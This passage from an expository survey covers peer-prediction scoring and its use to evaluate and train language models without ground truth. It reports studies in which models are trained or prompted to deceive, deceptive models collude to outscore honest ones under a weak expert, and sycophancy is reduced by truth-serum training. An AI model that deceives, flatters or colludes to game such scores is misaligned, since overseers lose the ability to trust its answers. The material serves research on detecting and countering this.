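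The hospitals can also sell probabilities, such as "70% benign". The payment then depends on the *overlap* between two forecasts. For each diagnosis, the designer multiplies the two probabilities, divides by how common the diagnosis is, and adds up the results. If 90% of images are benign, two forecasts of 70% have an overlap of 0.7² / 0.9 + 0.3² / 0.1 = 1.44. Each hospital earns

2 × (overlap − 1), averaged over forecasts for the same image,

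minus

(overlap² − 1), averaged over forecasts for different images.

A hospital that always forecasts 90% has an overlap of exactly 1 with any forecast, so it earns nothing.

A buyer who sees the labels while calculating these payments no longer has a reason to pay for them. Kong and colleagues therefore have the hospitals calculate the score by *secure multi-party computation*, a cryptographic method that reveals the result but not the inputs. A *smart contract*, a program that runs on a blockchain, holds the buyer's money during the exchange. This protects the trade, but the price still reflects only what the two hospitals' labels have in common.

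### Scoring a data set against other evidence

*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) points out that a seller can duplicate rows to raise the value of a data set if the buyer values it on its own, for example by how much it reduces her uncertainty about a statistical model. The remedy is to make the value depend on data the seller hasn't seen, such as another seller's. In *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020) pay each provider the mutual information between its data and the other providers' data, and prove that honesty is then always an equilibrium.

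The second source doesn't have to be a person or even use the same labels. In *Data Reliability Scoring*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a hospital that reports diagnoses to an insurer, which also has the results of cheap blood tests. Their *Gram determinant score* extends Kong's determinant payment by putting the test results in Bob's place. With two diagnoses and two test results, the score is the squared determinant of the joint table of diagnoses and results.

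Suppose 30% of patients are ill, and the test is positive for 80% of them and for 10% of healthy patients. Because determinants multiply, the score splits into a factor for the test and a factor for the reports:

- The test contributes (0.8 − 0.1)² = 0.49.
- Honest reports contribute (0.3 × 0.7)² = 0.044.
- If the hospital calls half of its healthy patients ill, the reports contribute (0.3 × 0.35)² = 0.011.

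The dishonest data set scores a quarter as much as the honest one. This ratio would be the same with a worse test, since only the first factor would change. The insurer can therefore rank data sets without knowing how good the test is. Chen and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only this score and rescaled versions of it have this property.

However, the ranking doesn't always follow the number of errors. A hospital that mislabels 14% of all its patients by calling healthy people ill scores 44% higher than one that mislabels 10% by calling ill people healthy. The second hospital makes fewer errors but misses a third of its ill patients. Chen and colleagues prove that no score can always rank data sets by their number of errors if the quality of the test is unknown. With two equally common labels, they guarantee a correct ranking only if both data sets have at most one error in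 256 labels and one has less than a quarter as many errors as the other.

In simulations, the score did better than this guarantee suggests. Chen and colleagues generated 4,000 labels in five categories, so they knew the correct labels, and corrupted up to half of them in six ways. The score fell steadily as corruption increased.

### Asking whether two answers have the same source

Language models write free text, so two honest answers rarely match word for word. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replace the match with a question to another language model, the *critic*: do these two texts come from the same source? The score is

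(share of same-source pairs it recognises) + (share of different-source pairs it recognises) − 1.

For the two hotel guests, a critic that answers "same hotel" whenever the reports match would give 0.722 + 0.484 − 1 = 0.206, which is the payment for agreement beyond chance.

Robertson and Koyejo tested the score on two translation data sets, seven summarisation data sets and one set of scientific peer reviews. They gave GPT-4o-mini about 30 instructions per data set. Some were to do the task faithfully, sometimes in an unusual style, and others were to distort the content or make little effort. They therefore knew which texts should score badly, though not whether each sentence was correct. As a baseline, they asked the same model which of two texts was better.

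| | Same-source question | Judge that sees the source | Judge that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sets where good texts clearly outscored bad ones | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Chance of ranking a faithful pair above a mixed pair | 73% | 66% | – |
| The same for Reddit summaries with altered surface features | 71–76% | 54–67% | 46–51% |

"Clearly" here means by more than half a standard deviation. A faithful pair contains two faithful texts, and a mixed pair contains one faithful text and one bad one. The alterations included changing letter case and adding padding. All the methods performed poorly on peer reviews, where ranking pairs with the same-source question was correct only 54% of the time.

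The score may partly reward writing like GPT-4o-mini. For news articles, summaries written by humans scored 0.636 on the same-source question, compared with 0.702 for the model's faithful summaries, and the other texts in the comparison came from GPT-4o-mini. Robertson and Koyejo describe the score as a measure of information shared with peers, "not correctness". They didn't test a model that makes its text easier to match by including as many details from the source as possible, useful or not.

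### When the score trains the model

A score used in training acts as a payment, because training makes high-scoring answers more common. The simplest reward is for matching the majority of a model's own answers to the same question. This is output agreement, with no deduction for matches that occur by chance. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) notes that this reward reinforces agreement whether or not the answer is correct.

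Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use Schoenebeck and Yu's source, target and expert instead. The expert is a small language model. An answer earns

ln(expert's probability of another model's answer, after reading this one) − ln(the same probability before reading it).

The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. The questions came from a set of 37,079 with known solutions, and the researchers used the solutions only to measure accuracy. With an expert of 135 million parameters, the retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as a judge.

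Qiu and colleagues also used the score to detect deception without any retraining. Judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while the peer score still worked with size gaps of more than 100 times. They argue that a weak expert relies more on the answer it reads because it can't solve the problem itself, so a misleading answer does more damage to its forecast.

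Some of the tests used only two reporters, both copies of a model, with one told to be honest and the other to deceive. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. Any difference in score is surprising, because if the expert's probabilities followed Bayes' rule, each answer would raise the probability of the other by the same factor, and both copies would get the same score from the comparison. The difference must come from the expert's limitations, so the designer can't rely on it with another expert.

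The correlation between score and accuracy also varies. Across subject areas, it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, it was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues explain that such correlations are always low when one of the two quantities can only be right or wrong, but this can't make a positive correlation negative.

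Their proof of honesty concerns average scores, but the training used the best and worst answers to each question. A guarantee about averages doesn't automatically apply to training of this kind, just as it doesn't automatically apply to bonuses and tournaments for people.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum to make a model less likely to tell users what they want to hear. Several answers from the model itself serve as the crowd. This training reduced sycophancy as much as training on correct answers did, but only if the reward included the score for forecasts.

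The determinant payment also has an application to language models. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had three models of about 7 billion parameters judge whether another model's answers were right. Each earned the determinant payment with each of the others, and adjusted its judgements over ten rounds to earn more. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four standard tests:

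| | Best baseline, by majority vote | Best single model beforehand | Majority vote after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 60.0 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 18.1 | 17.4 | 22.5 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise a gain of about 11 percentage points on MMLU over baselines that pool one strong model with two much weaker ones. The gain over the strong model alone is 8 points. On GPQA, which has four options per question, every figure is below the 25% expected from guessing. The theory also assumes that each model starts near a truthful policy and stays close to it.

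### Running one model many times

A designer with only one model could run it twice and treat the second run as the peer. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, shows why this undervalues the model. Suppose each task has the right answer "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and each run errs independently with probability *e*. The mutual information between the right answer and one run is

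ln 2 − *h*(*e*), where *h*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

Two runs disagree when exactly one of them errs, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). The information they share is therefore

ln 2 − *h*(2*e*(1 − *e*)).

With an error rate of 20%, one run carries 0.193 nats of information about the right answer, but two runs share only 0.066 nats, because comparing them includes the noise from both.

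Robertson recovers the larger quantity by measuring how long it takes for an answer to recur:

1. Run the model on a task and note its answer.
2. Run it again on the same task until it repeats that answer, and count the runs.
3. Run it on new, randomly chosen tasks until it gives that answer, and count those runs too.
4. Turn each count *n* into the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*n* − 1), which is zero if *n* is 1. Pay the sum for the new tasks minus the sum for the original task.

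If the search takes two runs on the original task and four on new ones, the payment is 1.83 − 1 = 0.83.

The sums work because, if each try succeeds with probability *p*, the sum averages exactly −ln *p*. A correct first answer recurs with probability 0.8 on the same task and 0.5 on new ones, so the payment averages ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.470. After a wrong first answer, it averages ln(0.2 / 0.5) = −0.916. The overall average is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193, which is Shannon's measure. No payment based on a fixed number of questions can average this measure exactly, but this one can because the number of runs is random.

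The drawback is the number of runs, which averages five in this example but has no upper limit. After a wrong first answer, the search on the original task takes more than ten runs about 11% of the time.

A version that needs fewer runs starts by running the model once more on the same task, and pays −1 if the answers differ. If they match, it runs the model on new tasks until the same answer appears again, and pays one less than the number of new tasks tried. Here the payment averages 0.68 × 1 − 0.32 × 1 = 0.36, which is a different measure of the same information, and the procedure takes 3.36 runs on average. The payment varies widely when an answer is rare. If "yes" is right for 1% of tasks and the model is always correct, the model earns 1 on average with a standard deviation of 14.

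For free text, a critic decides which answers count as the same and must sort them into groups that don't overlap. Merging groups can never raise the average payment. The model and the critic must each follow a fixed rule throughout, because a model that could see how long the search was taking might change its answers.

Robertson anticipates the objection that copies of a model are not independent witnesses. The method requires only that the runs be independent once the task is fixed. This answers the statistical objection, but a model may make the same mistake every time it is given a task. Suppose the model still gets 20% of tasks wrong and still says "yes" half the time, but makes the same mistakes in every run. Its answers then always match, and the cheaper payment rises from 0.36 to 1 although the model is no more accurate. Swapping every "yes" and "no" doesn't change the score either,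 so a model that is wrong 80% of the time can earn as much as one that is right 80% of the time.

The designer should also draw each run separately. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that one model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali detected no pattern when the answers were drawn independently, but one appeared when all questions in a pass shared a random seed or the same examples in the prompt.

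### Mistakes that models share

Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random errors. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies.

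Other studies point the same way:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

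Shared errors raise peer scores. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. If their errors are independent, they match on 68% of questions and score 0.18, which is 0.68 minus the 0.50 expected by chance. If they make exactly the same errors, they always match and score 0.50.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues assume that their models' judgements are independent once the truth is fixed, on the grounds that the models run separately. But running the models separately doesn't remove what they learned from similar data, so they may still make the same mistakes. The determinant payment can make honest reporting best without the independence assumption, but the designer needs that assumption to treat agreement as evidence of the truth.

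Training makes the problem worse because it can move two models towards a shared misconception, much as people can coordinate on a hotel's name. The proofs show that a model can't gain by garbling a signal it already has, but training also changes which features of a question the model responds to.

To address the concern that their score only rewards similarity, Qiu and colleagues repeated their tests with models from different families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Weak experts could still detect deception. Similarity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that models from different families still share many honest mistakes. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that collusion remains unsolved. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models outscored honest ones once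 they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller expert, the honest models usually still scored higher.

A designer who suspects that workers share a particular source can remove its influence. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) does this for crowd workers who may copy their labels from a chatbot. The designer gets labels from a language model, then measures how strongly two workers' labels correlate among items to which the model gave the same label. If both workers copied that model, their labels have no correlation within these groups. Honest workers earn only for what they notice beyond the model's label, so the method pays little where the model is accurate.

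The same correction is harder to apply to two language models, because their common source is training data that the designer may never see. A model used as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake itself, so Kim and colleagues recommend measuring this bias directly for each pair of judge and model, on questions with known answers.
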